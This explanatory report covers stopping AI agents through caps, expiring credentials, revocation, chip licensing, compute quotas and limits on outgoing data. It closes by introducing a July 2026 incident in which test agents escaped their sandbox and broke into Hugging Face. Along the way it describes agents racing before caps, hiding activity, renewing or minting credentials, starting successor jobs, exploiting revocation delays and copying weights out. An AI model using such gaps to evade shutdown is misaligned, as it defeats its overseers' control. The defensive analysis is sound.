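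Agents could produce a magnet effect of their own. Suppose ten agents share a daily allowance of 1,000 purchases, and each knows how much is left. When the allowance runs low, an agent that waits may get nothing, so each has a reason to buy early, including things it might never need. The allowance then runs out sooner. Giving each agent its own allowance removes the race between them, though a single agent might still hurry a risky step to finish before a cap stops it. (Agents could react to an expected shutdown in other ways too, such as hiding what they do.)

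The trading evidence suggests that a pause should disrupt the agent's task very little. If the system saves the agent's work and a person reviews it promptly, the agent gains little by rushing. The overseer should also set the cap that ends the run well above the one that causes a short pause. If the two were as close together as China's 5% and 7% thresholds, an agent could reach the second before anyone had finished reviewing the first pause.

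### One exchange, many routes

All E-mini trading takes place on CME, as Kirilenko and colleagues point out, so CME sees every order and can stop all trading at once. US shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, which made the Flash Crash harder to contain. Regulators dealt with this by giving the exchange that lists a stock authority over its trading halts. When that exchange declares a regulatory halt, every other venue has to stop trading the stock until the listing exchange clears it to resume (Federal Register, 2025).

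The stock-market halts in March 2020 didn't reach every market at once. The futures exchange CME did not receive the data feed that carried the stock-market halt, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading in the related futures by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts began.

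An AI agent may work through an email service, two cloud providers and a payment company. Each sees only its own part of what the agent does, and none has to stop serving the agent when another does. Caps set separately at each service also add up, so an agent with a $1,000 limit at each of three providers can spend $3,000. An exchange can cancel trades afterwards, but the results of an agent's actions often can't be undone, because someone has already read the email or copied the data.

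A gateway that handles all of an agent's requests would restore some of the exchange's advantage. Like a broker under Rule 15c3-5, it could total the agent's payments across every service and refuse the next one. But it couldn't count payments from an account it doesn't control.

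## Credentials that expire

To stop an agent that uses several companies' services, an overseer without a gateway would have to contact each company in turn. It is simpler to give the agent credentials that expire. A credential is a password, key or similar data that a program presents to show that it may use a service, and the issuer is whoever grants and renews it. If all the agent's credentials last 15 minutes, the issuer can stop renewing them, and within 15 minutes every service will refuse the agent's requests without anyone having to alert the companies.

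### Leases

Computer scientists call a right of this kind a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They were working on networks where computers keep local copies of files from a central server. Local copies make the computers faster, but a copy goes out of date when someone changes the original. In their scheme, a computer that fetches a file also receives a lease of, say, 10 seconds. During that time, the server won't let anyone change the file without the computer's approval. Afterwards, the computer has to check with the server before using its copy.

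When someone wants to install a new version of the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to run out and then goes ahead. The server can therefore take back a right within 10 seconds without reaching the holder.

The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton use as a comparison, worked more like a stop command. Its leases in effect never ended, and the server notified computers when a file changed. If a notice didn't get through, the server made the change anyway, and the computer it couldn't reach could keep using the old version. Andrew's designers limited the damage by having computers check in every ten minutes.

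Short leases need more renewals, but the cost falls quickly as the lease gets longer. If a program uses something *R* times a second and renews a lease of *t* seconds only when it needs to, then:

*share of uses that need a request to the issuer = 1 ÷ (1 + R × t)*

An agent making 2 calls a second under a 10-second lease has to contact the issuer for 1 call in 21, or about 5%. A 15-minute lease removes nearly all of those contacts, but lets the agent make up to 1,800 calls after its last renewal instead of 20. Gray and Cheriton found a similar pattern in measurements of real file use. With 10-second leases, the server's total load was within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never expired.

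They also describe an easy way to stop many holders at once. For files that every computer uses, the server can broadcast a renewal to all the computers at regular intervals. To change one of those files, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the last renewal to expire. An overseer could stop 1,000 agents the same way, by leaving them out of the next renewal.

### Whose clock decides

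A lease relies on clocks. According to Gray and Cheriton, a holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that has already ended. A server whose clock runs fast causes the same conflict from the other side, because it treats the lease as over while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only produce extra renewals. The two clocks don't have to show the same time, provided that neither drifts by more than a known amount. The holder then subtracts an allowance:

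*usable term = granted term − message delay − allowance for clock error*

In this scheme, the holder itself determines when its lease has ended. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages, but not machines that misbehave in arbitrary ways.

Even a well-behaved program can act after its lease expires. Suppose a program checks its lease, finds one second left and prepares to delete some files. Its computer then freezes for a minute. When the computer recovers, the program sends the delete command, although its lease ended 59 seconds earlier and another program may now be using the files. The storage service can prevent this only by checking the lease when the command arrives and refusing the command if the lease has expired. This check is essential for an AI agent, which may not stop by itself if it is trying to finish a task.

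Expiry then depends on the service's own clock. If that clock runs two minutes behind the issuer's, a 15-minute credential works for 17 minutes, and the agent can make 240 extra calls. The same happens if the service accepts credentials two minutes late to allow for differences between clocks. The agent also mustn't be able to change the service's clock.

### Why browsers stopped relying on revocation

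Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. It should be faster than waiting for expiry, but someone has to notice the trouble and act, and word of the cancellation then has to reach whatever checks the credential. Revocation has a long history of failures on the web.

A website's certificate ties its domain name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can verify that it has reached the real site. Companies and nonprofits called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explains how browsers checked for revocation. Each certificate contained the address of a service that the browser could query for the certificate's status.

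Browser makers had to decide what a browser should do when it asks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer. A "hard-fail" browser rejects the certificate, and a "soft-fail" browser accepts it. Browser makers chose soft-fail because internet connections are unreliable and hotel Wi-Fi login pages often block the check. With hard-fail, an attacker could also have blocked access to many websites by flooding one checking service with traffic.

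But to use a stolen certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, and someone who can do that can usually also block the check. The browser then accepts the revoked certificate. An earlier post by ImperialViolet (2012) compares soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". If the attacker can't block the check, they can supply a signed answer from before the revocation. These answers typically stayed valid for several days. By 2014, Chrome had stopped making most of these checks and instead received a daily list of the most important revocations.

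Revocation can still be useful in some settings. Langley thought soft-fail checks were worthwhile for signed software, because an attacker who can email someone a program often can't intercept that person's traffic. Unlike browser makers, a company that runs AI agents controls both the gateway and the list of revoked credentials, so it can choose hard-fail if it accepts that its agents will sometimes stop unnecessarily.

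*Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most web browsers still generally proceed when the revocation-checking service doesn't answer. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a proposal to the body where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, notes that authorities must revoke certain certificates within 24 hours but don't consistently do so. It calls relying on revocation alone "untenable" but describes expiry dates and their enforcement as "incredibly reliable". A browser needs only the certificate and a clock to enforce an expiry date.

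### Shorter certificates

The Forum adopted the ballot in April 2025. It cuts the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47. No member voted against it, though five certificate authorities abstained. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the intermediate steps, and *47-Day TLS Certificates* confirms that the first took effect in March 2026. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, is moving ahead of the schedule. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) gives its own dates:

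| From | Maximum life under the Forum's rules | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| February 10, 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| February 16, 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Langley suggested in 2014 that certificates lasting only days would make revocation largely unnecessary. Since January 2026, any website owner has been able to get a 160-hour certificate, which lasts just over six days, from Let's Encrypt. McPherrin says in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (2026) that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make these the default, because not every site has fully automated its renewals.

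A missed certificate renewal is like a false trip, because browsers then reject a legitimate site. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) warns site owners to check their scripts for renewal times set as a fixed number of days. A script that renews every 80 days works with a 90-day certificate but is too late for a 64-day one.

Let's Encrypt recommends renewing a certificate about two-thirds of the way through its life. With a 160-hour certificate, this leaves about 53 hours to fix a failed renewal. With a 15-minute credential, it leaves 5 minutes, so an issuer outage longer than that would begin shutting agents down. Renewing every 5 minutes instead would let agents keep running through a 10-minute outage. An agent could still run for at most 15 minutes after its last renewal.

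Expiry also limits the harm from changes that nobody reports. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) followed 675,000 certificates that were still valid after their domain names had lapsed. About 33,000 were for names that someone had since registered again. A previous owner who still held the key could have impersonated the new owner until the certificate expired or an authority revoked it.

### Deleted keys that still work

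Cloud companies can revoke credentials on their own servers, without relying on a browser to check them, but revocation can still be slow. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, by Leon, describes the security company Aikido's tests of API keys, which are strings of characters that a program sends with each request to identify itself. In each of 10 trials, the testers created a key, deleted it and then sent 3 to 5 requests a second until Google's servers stopped accepting them. The deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16.

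The delay arises because news of the deletion spreads gradually across Google's servers. Some refuse the key within seconds while others still accept it, so a caller can keep trying until a request gets through. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Other types of credential stopped working much sooner:

| Credential | Delay after deletion | Attempts at 2 calls a second |
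|---|---|---|
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | 960 to 2,760 |
| Newer Gemini API key | about 1 minute | about 120 |
| Google service account key | about 5 seconds | about 10 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key | 4 seconds | 8 |

The researcher Eduard Agavriloae found the four-second delay at AWS, and Leon reports that it was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted key. An agent would need only one of its eight attempts to succeed.

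Google closed Aikido's report without fixing the delay. As Leon understands it, Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security flaw. Leon replies that Google already revokes service account keys in about 5 seconds at the same scale, and advises users to assume that a deleted API key keeps working for 30 minutes. In about half the trials, a 15-minute credential issued at the moment of deletion would have expired before the deleted key stopped working.

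Faster revocation is possible in principle. *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked key would be revoked or being revoked within 60 seconds of its discovery. A machine making 2 calls a second could make about 120 calls in that time. But the 60 seconds start only when someone finds the leak, whereas an expiry date takes effect even if nobody does.

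### How many calls a credential allows

The credential that an agent presents with each call is usually a token, a piece of data that records what the holder may do and until when. The table shows the maximum number of calls that an agent making 2 calls a second can make after trouble starts if the issuer refuses the next renewal.

| Life of the credential | Most calls after trouble starts |
|---|---|
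| 10 seconds | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| 1 hour | 7,200 |
| 160 hours | 1,152,000 |
| 90 days | 15,552,000 |

The worst case is trouble that starts just after a renewal. An agent that renews its 15-minute token every 10 minutes has between 5 and 15 minutes left, so on average it could make about 1,200 more calls.

These figures assume that the issuer learns of the trouble before the next renewal. Expiry doesn't detect anything, so the full sum is:

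*longest exposure = time until the issuer learns of the trouble + life of the credential + clock error*

If a person needs 30 minutes to notice a problem and tell the issuer, an agent with a 15-minute token can continue for up to 45 minutes and make 5,400 calls. With a 90-day token, it could make about 15.6 million. The overseer should also revoke the token at once, since that may work sooner, and the token will still expire if revocation fails.

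One agent can hold tokens that expire at different times. Gray and Cheriton suggest that a server could set a separate term for each file, down to zero for files that many computers often change. With a zero term, a computer has to ask the server each time it uses the file. A company might let an agent read documents for an hour on one token but require a new approval for each deletion or payment.

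### Giving agents their own identity

The easiest way to give an agent access is to hand it an employee's password or a permanent key. The service then can't tell the agent's requests from the employee's, and the overseer can't cut off one without cutting off the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard, are both working on identity for AI agents.

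Two existing techniques address parts of the problem. With workload identity, the platform that runs a program confirms which program it is, and the issuer then gives the program a short-lived token. Nobody has to store a permanent key where the agent could find it. With delegated tokens, an employee passes some of their rights to the agent, and the token can name both of them. A service can then refuse the agent while still accepting the employee.

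If a parent agent creates a helper agent whose token outlasts the parent's, the helper can keep working after the overseer has stopped the parent. The issuer should therefore make every helper's token expire no later than its parent's, and refuse to renew it once the parent has lost access.

Neither technique shows that an agent is behaving well. Workload identity confirms only which program is making a request, so it has the same weakness as a heartbeat that a program sends about itself.

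### What an agent may do after its time is up

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies expiry to robots controlled by a language model. An operator signs a "mission" that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and an end time. In the paper's example, a hospital robot has until 14:30 to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. A separate program, the gate, checks every action against the signed mission and refuses any that is outside its limits or after the end time. The model can propose a later end time, but the change requires a new signature.

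The researchers tested the gate by giving two language models misleading instructions, such as a printed notice that changed the destination. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate refused all 109. The trials covered problems such as wrong destinations, objects and permissions, but none involved an expired mission. The results therefore support the claim that a simple program can enforce a signed limit more strongly than the claim that expiry works in practice.

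Refusing every action can leave a robot in a dangerous position, for example gripping something too hard. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore keep a small set of emergency actions available, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, moving to a marked safe position and asking for human help. A separate policy allows each one only under narrow conditions.

Those conditions are easy to get wrong. In an early test, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission didn't include that condition, so the gate let the robot return when its battery wasn't low. After the developers added the condition, the gate refused the same action.

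For a software agent, the emergency set might include saving its work, alerting a person and reversing a half-finished payment. Reversing a payment requires access to money, so the permission should cover only that payment and go to a separate clean-up program instead of the agent. An agent with emergency permissions broad enough for ordinary work could keep working after its credential expired.

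The gate also needs a trustworthy clock and a reliable record of which missions are finished. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that restoring the record from an old copy could make a completed mission active again. The mission's end time limits that damage, since the gate would still reject the mission after that time.

### Renewals that check nothing

Expiry stops an agent only if someone or something can refuse the renewal. Most websites that use Let's Encrypt renew automatically, and their software currently has to prove again that it controls the domain. Let's Encrypt is helping to standardise another method, in which the owner publishes a record once and the software can then renew without changing that record.

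That makes sense for a website, where the aim is to confirm who controls the domain. If a company approved its agents' renewals in the same way, each renewal would show only that nobody had cancelled the original approval. Even if its token expired every 15 minutes, the agent would run until someone removed the record, and removing the record is a stop command.

Automatic renewal can also preserve access that nobody is using. Gray and Cheriton point out that a computer that renews its leases in advance will keep renewing them while it is idle. An agent that an employee set up and forgot could keep its access for years this way.

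Each renewal should therefore depend on recent evidence, such as a clean report from the monitor (as in the two-layer heartbeat arrangement) or confirmation that the agent's task is still open.

### Other credentials

An agent that can reach the issuer of its credentials can give itself more time by renewing them. Langley describes a similar problem with certificates. An attacker who controls a website can pass the checks for a new certificate, so if the owner has one revoked, the attacker can get another from a different authority. Short certificate lifetimes don't help, because the attacker can keep renewing for as long as they control the site.

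An agent's token should therefore not allow it to create accounts, issue keys or extend its own access. The issuer, like the gateway, should run under an account that the agent can't use. Administrators also need to remove spare credentials from the files, messages and settings that the agent can read.

An agent can usually find out when its token expires. Knowing this is harmless in itself, because the service will refuse a late request regardless. The danger is that the agent will use its remaining minutes to obtain another credential or start a process that will continue without one.

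### Harm that outlasts the token

Short-lived tokens limit harm that takes many calls, but they do little to prevent harm that takes only one, such as deleting a database. The company still has to withhold permission for such actions or require approval each time.

A single call can also have effects that continue after the token expires. Suppose an agent sets up an hourly job that copies customer records to an outside server. The scheduling service runs the job under its own credentials, so it keeps running without the agent's token, making 8,760 copies a year. Similarly, a server the agent rented will keep running, and an email rule it created will keep forwarding messages. Some services check a token only when a program connects, so a connection that is already open may outlast the token.

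A company can deal with some of this by tying whatever an agent creates to the agent's lease. The scheduler would check that the lease was still valid before each run, and the gateway would keep a list of new jobs, servers and rules for a clean-up program to remove when the lease ends. If the agent had been asked to create something permanent, such as a nightly backup, a named employee could take it over, and it would lapse if nobody did.

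An agent whose credentials have expired can't use the services that check them, but it can keep running on its own computer and working with any data it has already copied. To stop that as well, the expiring permission has to cover the computing power the agent runs on.

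## Chips and data centres that need permission to run

Stopping the chips that run an AI agent ends its planning as well as its access to other services, whereas an expired credential can end only its access. Researchers have proposed AI chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, and data-centre operators can set simpler limits on power, running time and outgoing data.

### A licence for each chip

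In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its software was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. A likely first use would be enforcing US export controls.

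Researchers call this offline licensing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip's owner passes it to the issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key, which it keeps away from the chip.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
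4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

The nonce prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The chip holds no secret worth stealing, because a public key can check signatures but can't create them. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since someone could carry the nonces and licences on a storage device.

Petrie chose a dead-man switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so anyone who unplugs the chip to steal it loses the remaining allowance. An honest owner also loses it in a power failure and needs new licences before restarting.

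A broader idea, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would have the chip also check other rules, such as limits on the type and size of a computation. Several countries could agree on those rules. Petrie suggests that a licence might one day cover only particular AI models. An issuer could then stop one model without stopping everything else on the same chips.

### What exists so far

According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some commercial hardware already needs an operating licence. But companies didn't generally design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to close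 the gaps.

In a small demonstration in November 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a Wired story excerpted by CNAS (2024). The demonstration controlled access to one model, whereas offline licensing would control the chip itself.

For AI chips, offline licensing is still only a proposal. The version quickest to deploy would use firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a design meant to be deployable by chip makers within a year, ideally as an update to chips they have already sold. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes built-in off-switches and states in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs, the type of chip that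 most AI systems run on, don't have them.

### How long a chip runs after its last licence

If an issuer grants a 30-day licence and discovers a problem an hour later, the chip can keep running for almost 30 more days. Licences involve the same trade-off between exposure and reliability as credentials. The table assumes that a chip runs constantly and supports an agent taking 2 actions a second, and that the owner renews each licence two-thirds of the way through its term.

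| Licence covers | Most actions after the last renewal | Longest issuer outage that stops no chips | Renewals a day for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5,184,000 | 10 days | 50,000 |
| 1 day | 172,800 | 8 hours | 1.5 million |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 20 minutes | 36 million |
| 1 minute | 120 | 20 seconds | 2.16 billion |

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or send the messages another way. That makes licensing far too slow to stop a runaway agent, but it suits slower problems, such as smuggled chips or a months-long training run that a government has forbidden.

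The time left also depends on what the chip counts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers. Counting work avoids the need for a trustworthy calendar clock, but then:

*longest run after the last renewal = unspent allowance ÷ rate of use*

A licence for 30 days' worth of operations will last 120 days if the chip runs a quarter of the time. Petrie's firmware design would ideally store several licences in advance to prevent interruptions, and each spare licence would lengthen the wait before the chip runs out.

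A data-centre operator who wants to stop an agent can do it much faster than an expiring licence would. The licence matters when the operator can't or won't stop the chips, or when nobody knows where the chips are. A sensible arrangement would therefore combine an outside licence lasting days or weeks with a heartbeat signal that the operator's own monitor sends inside the data centre every few seconds.

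Shorter licences also give the issuer more power over its customers. With a 30-day licence, a company in a dispute with the issuer has up to a month to go to court or find other chips before its own stop working, but with a one-day licence it has at most a day. The issuer might be a foreign government, and the dispute might have nothing to do with AI safety.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

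Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips are in CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so a switch that an attacker could trigger would put many people at risk. The company compares the idea to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It does not object to tools such as "remote wipe" on a phone, because those are optional and the user controls them.

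Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but let the government read them using keys held in reserve. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and Nvidia says the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

CNAS had already argued in 2024 that chip licensing doesn't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and that it should mainly apply to specialised data-centre chips. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is also imperfect, because the Clipper Chip's keys would have let the government read private messages, while a licensing key would let the issuer decide whether a chip runs. Offline licensing also has no shutdown command for hackers to send.

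But if hackers knocked out the issuer for longer than the licences last, every chip that depended on it would stop. Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure is therefore strong, even though the weak point is the issuer and not the chip. Exempting scanners and radar would protect them directly, but a hospital may also rent computing from a data centre whose chips need licences.

As a compromise, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* allows for a chip that slows down instead of stopping when its licence is used up. A hospital's software might keep working at a tenth of its usual speed. An AI agent would also keep working, but if it normally took 2 actions a second, it would now take 1 every five seconds, giving an overseer ten times as long to respond.

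### Who holds the signing key

Anyone who steals the issuer's private key can sign unlimited licences. If someone destroys every copy of the key, the chips stop permanently when their allowances run out. More backups protect against destruction but make theft easier. Petrie recommends storing keys in special hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock them all.

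Petrie also suggests splitting the power to sign among several independent parties. If there are *n* keyholders and a licence needs *k* signatures, then:

*keys a thief needs = k*

*refusals that stop the chips = n − k + 1*

If a licence needs signatures from all five keyholders, a thief has to steal five keys, but any one keyholder can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. If it needs only three of the five, a thief has to steal three keys, and three keyholders have to agree to refuse before the chips shut down. This arrangement makes it harder for one government to misuse the system, provided that the keyholders are independent, but it also makes an emergency stop slower.

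*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt AI development that needs a lot of computing power. It names forged licences as a key risk. Forgers have more to gain if governments rely on licensing alone.

### Ten thousand off-switches

An owner with enough money and skill could try to alter the chip so that it ignores the licence. Petrie wrote that a firmware version could be vulnerable to a sophisticated attack on a single component. The newer design would put thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each would have its own allowance and control something the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the parts around them.

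Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 chip.

But adding blocks makes false stops more likely, because a single block can "trip" the chip, in plant engineers' terms. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly locking each year, a chip with 10,000 blocks has about a 1% chance of being stopped, and a company with 100,000 such chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Petrie acknowledges that a flawed block could stop legitimate use, but expects the usual methods for testing chip components to keep the risk down.

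Thousands of identical blocks may also share a flaw. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. An insider at the factory could sabotage all the blocks, so inspectors would have to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved designs.

The stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. That threshold suits a covert billion-dollar project, the main opponent Petrie has in mind, but a single AI system may need far fewer chips. A model with 2 terabytes of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s.

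### Chips without the switch

A new off-switch does nothing about the chips that companies already own. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and build, and longer to displace the old. The paper cites an estimate by the researchers Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued, and every new chip had an off-switch, then:

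*share of computing power without an off-switch = ½^(months ÷ 10)*

The share of computing power without a switch would fall to half after 10 months and to an eighth after 30. The total amount without a switch would shrink only as old chips wore out.

A firmware update could reach some of these chips sooner, but an owner who has smuggled them has a strong reason not to install it. CNAS suggests building the first licences into chips as they are exported, then designing later chips to reveal any attempt to tamper with them. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and visit them to check for signs of tampering.

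### The Chip Security Act

U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act*, which members introduced in May 2025, would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". These mechanisms would track chips rather than stop them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options in the draft are inspections, statements from companies, and signals that chips send to show their location. If a chip fails to send one of these signals, officials may have reason to look for it, but the chip keeps running.

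The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

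On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The requirement is compatible with Nvidia's objection to kill switches, since verifying where a chip is doesn't give anyone the power to turn it off.

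The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on March 26, 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031. In June, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published text for an amendment that calls for outside experts to advise on the mechanisms and for a report to Congress within 210 days of enactment.

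In July, lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. China objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval they needed to join the package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Act had not become law as of December 4, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

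### Power, running time and quotas

The bluntest way for a data-centre operator to stop an AI system is to cut the power. This works on any chip, whatever the software is doing. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the outside supply fails, so the operator has to cut the power after the point where the backup joins, and staff should test that this works. A power cut also cuts off every other customer on the same circuit. The model's weights stay on disk, so anyone with access can restart the model when the power returns.

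A time limit on each job is more precise. Operators of shared computing clusters commonly require one, and the program that assigns jobs to chips ends any job that runs over. An AI agent running as one of these jobs would lose its computing power when the time ran out. But if the agent can submit new jobs, it can start a successor just before the limit, so a person or a separate monitor should approve any job that continues an old one.

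A quota limits the total amount of computing instead of the time:

*hours until the quota runs out = quota in chip-hours ÷ chips in use*

An agent with a quota of 100 chip-hours can use one chip for about four days. If it starts copies of itself on 1,000 chips, the quota runs out in 6 minutes. The faster the agent spreads, the sooner it stops, which a fixed time limit can't achieve. This works only if the copies all draw on the same quota and the agent can't open a second account.

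Like a short-lived token, a quota does little to prevent harm that takes a single action, such as sending a fraudulent payment.

### Keeping the weights in

Stopping the chips in one data centre doesn't help if a copy of the model is running elsewhere. To make a copy, someone has to move the weights out, and the weights are large. A cap on outgoing data exploits their size:

*time for a full copy to leave = size of the weights ÷ rate of outgoing data*

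Transferring 2 terabytes takes less than 6 hours at 100 megabytes a second, but about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. Most controls make the response faster, while limiting the transfer rate gives overseers more time to respond. The extra time is useful only if someone is watching for a steady flow of data to an unexpected place.

A cap on network traffic, like a spending cap, has to cover the whole data centre and not each machine separately. A thief may also be able to compress the weights, and sending them out at a quarter of their original size would take under 6 days. The cap doesn't stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a disk.

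The cap on outgoing data must be high enough for the service's ordinary use. If a chatbot sends each user about 200 bytes of text a second, 1 megabyte a second serves 5,000 users at a time. Images and video would need far more bandwidth. A service with millions of users needs a much higher cap, at least on the machines that answer them, which also hold the model's weights. The operator can let those machines send text only through a separate gateway that limits how much each user receives.

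The cap on outgoing data has to be low enough that a complete copy can't leave before the licence expires. With a 30-day licence and a cap of 1 megabyte a second, a copy could leave a week before the chips stopped. The operator therefore needs a lower cap or a quicker way to stop the chips.

The cap does little to stop most of what an agent might do wrong, because a stolen password, an order to a bank or a short piece of malicious code is small enough to pass through in an instant.

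### An AI system that has already spread

Compute limits can no longer end an incident once copies of an agent are running on unlicensed machines. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a targeted measure, such as blocking access, can stop a person from misusing a commercial AI service. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination among the companies that control those measures.

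Coordination takes time, partly because people first have to work out what they are dealing with. RAND, an American research organisation, asked participants to play senior White House advisers responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that establishing who was behind the attack was key to shaping the international response.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, considers three measures for an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. The study covers only measures that the United States might carry out quickly and alone, so it leaves out local steps such as cutting power to data centres, which Vermeer says are probably critical to a wider strategy.

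The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. By Vermeer's estimate, each detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, spaced out in time so the atmosphere could recover. The walls of a data centre might still protect the chips inside. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people need as well as the AI system. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

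Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and work together. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic and translate website names into addresses, and physically disconnecting key equipment. The internet has so many alternative routes that none of these methods would be likely to shut it down completely, and all of them would disrupt services people depend on. Copies already running could also continue without a connection.

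The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue one. This would be more targeted but is speculative, and people might lose control of these programs too. Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against a system that has spread this far, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis.

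## The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was far smaller than the ones RAND imagined, but it was real, and staff had to stop the agents. OpenAI later published a timeline that gives many of the events to the minute, so readers can work out how long each stop took and how that time was spent.

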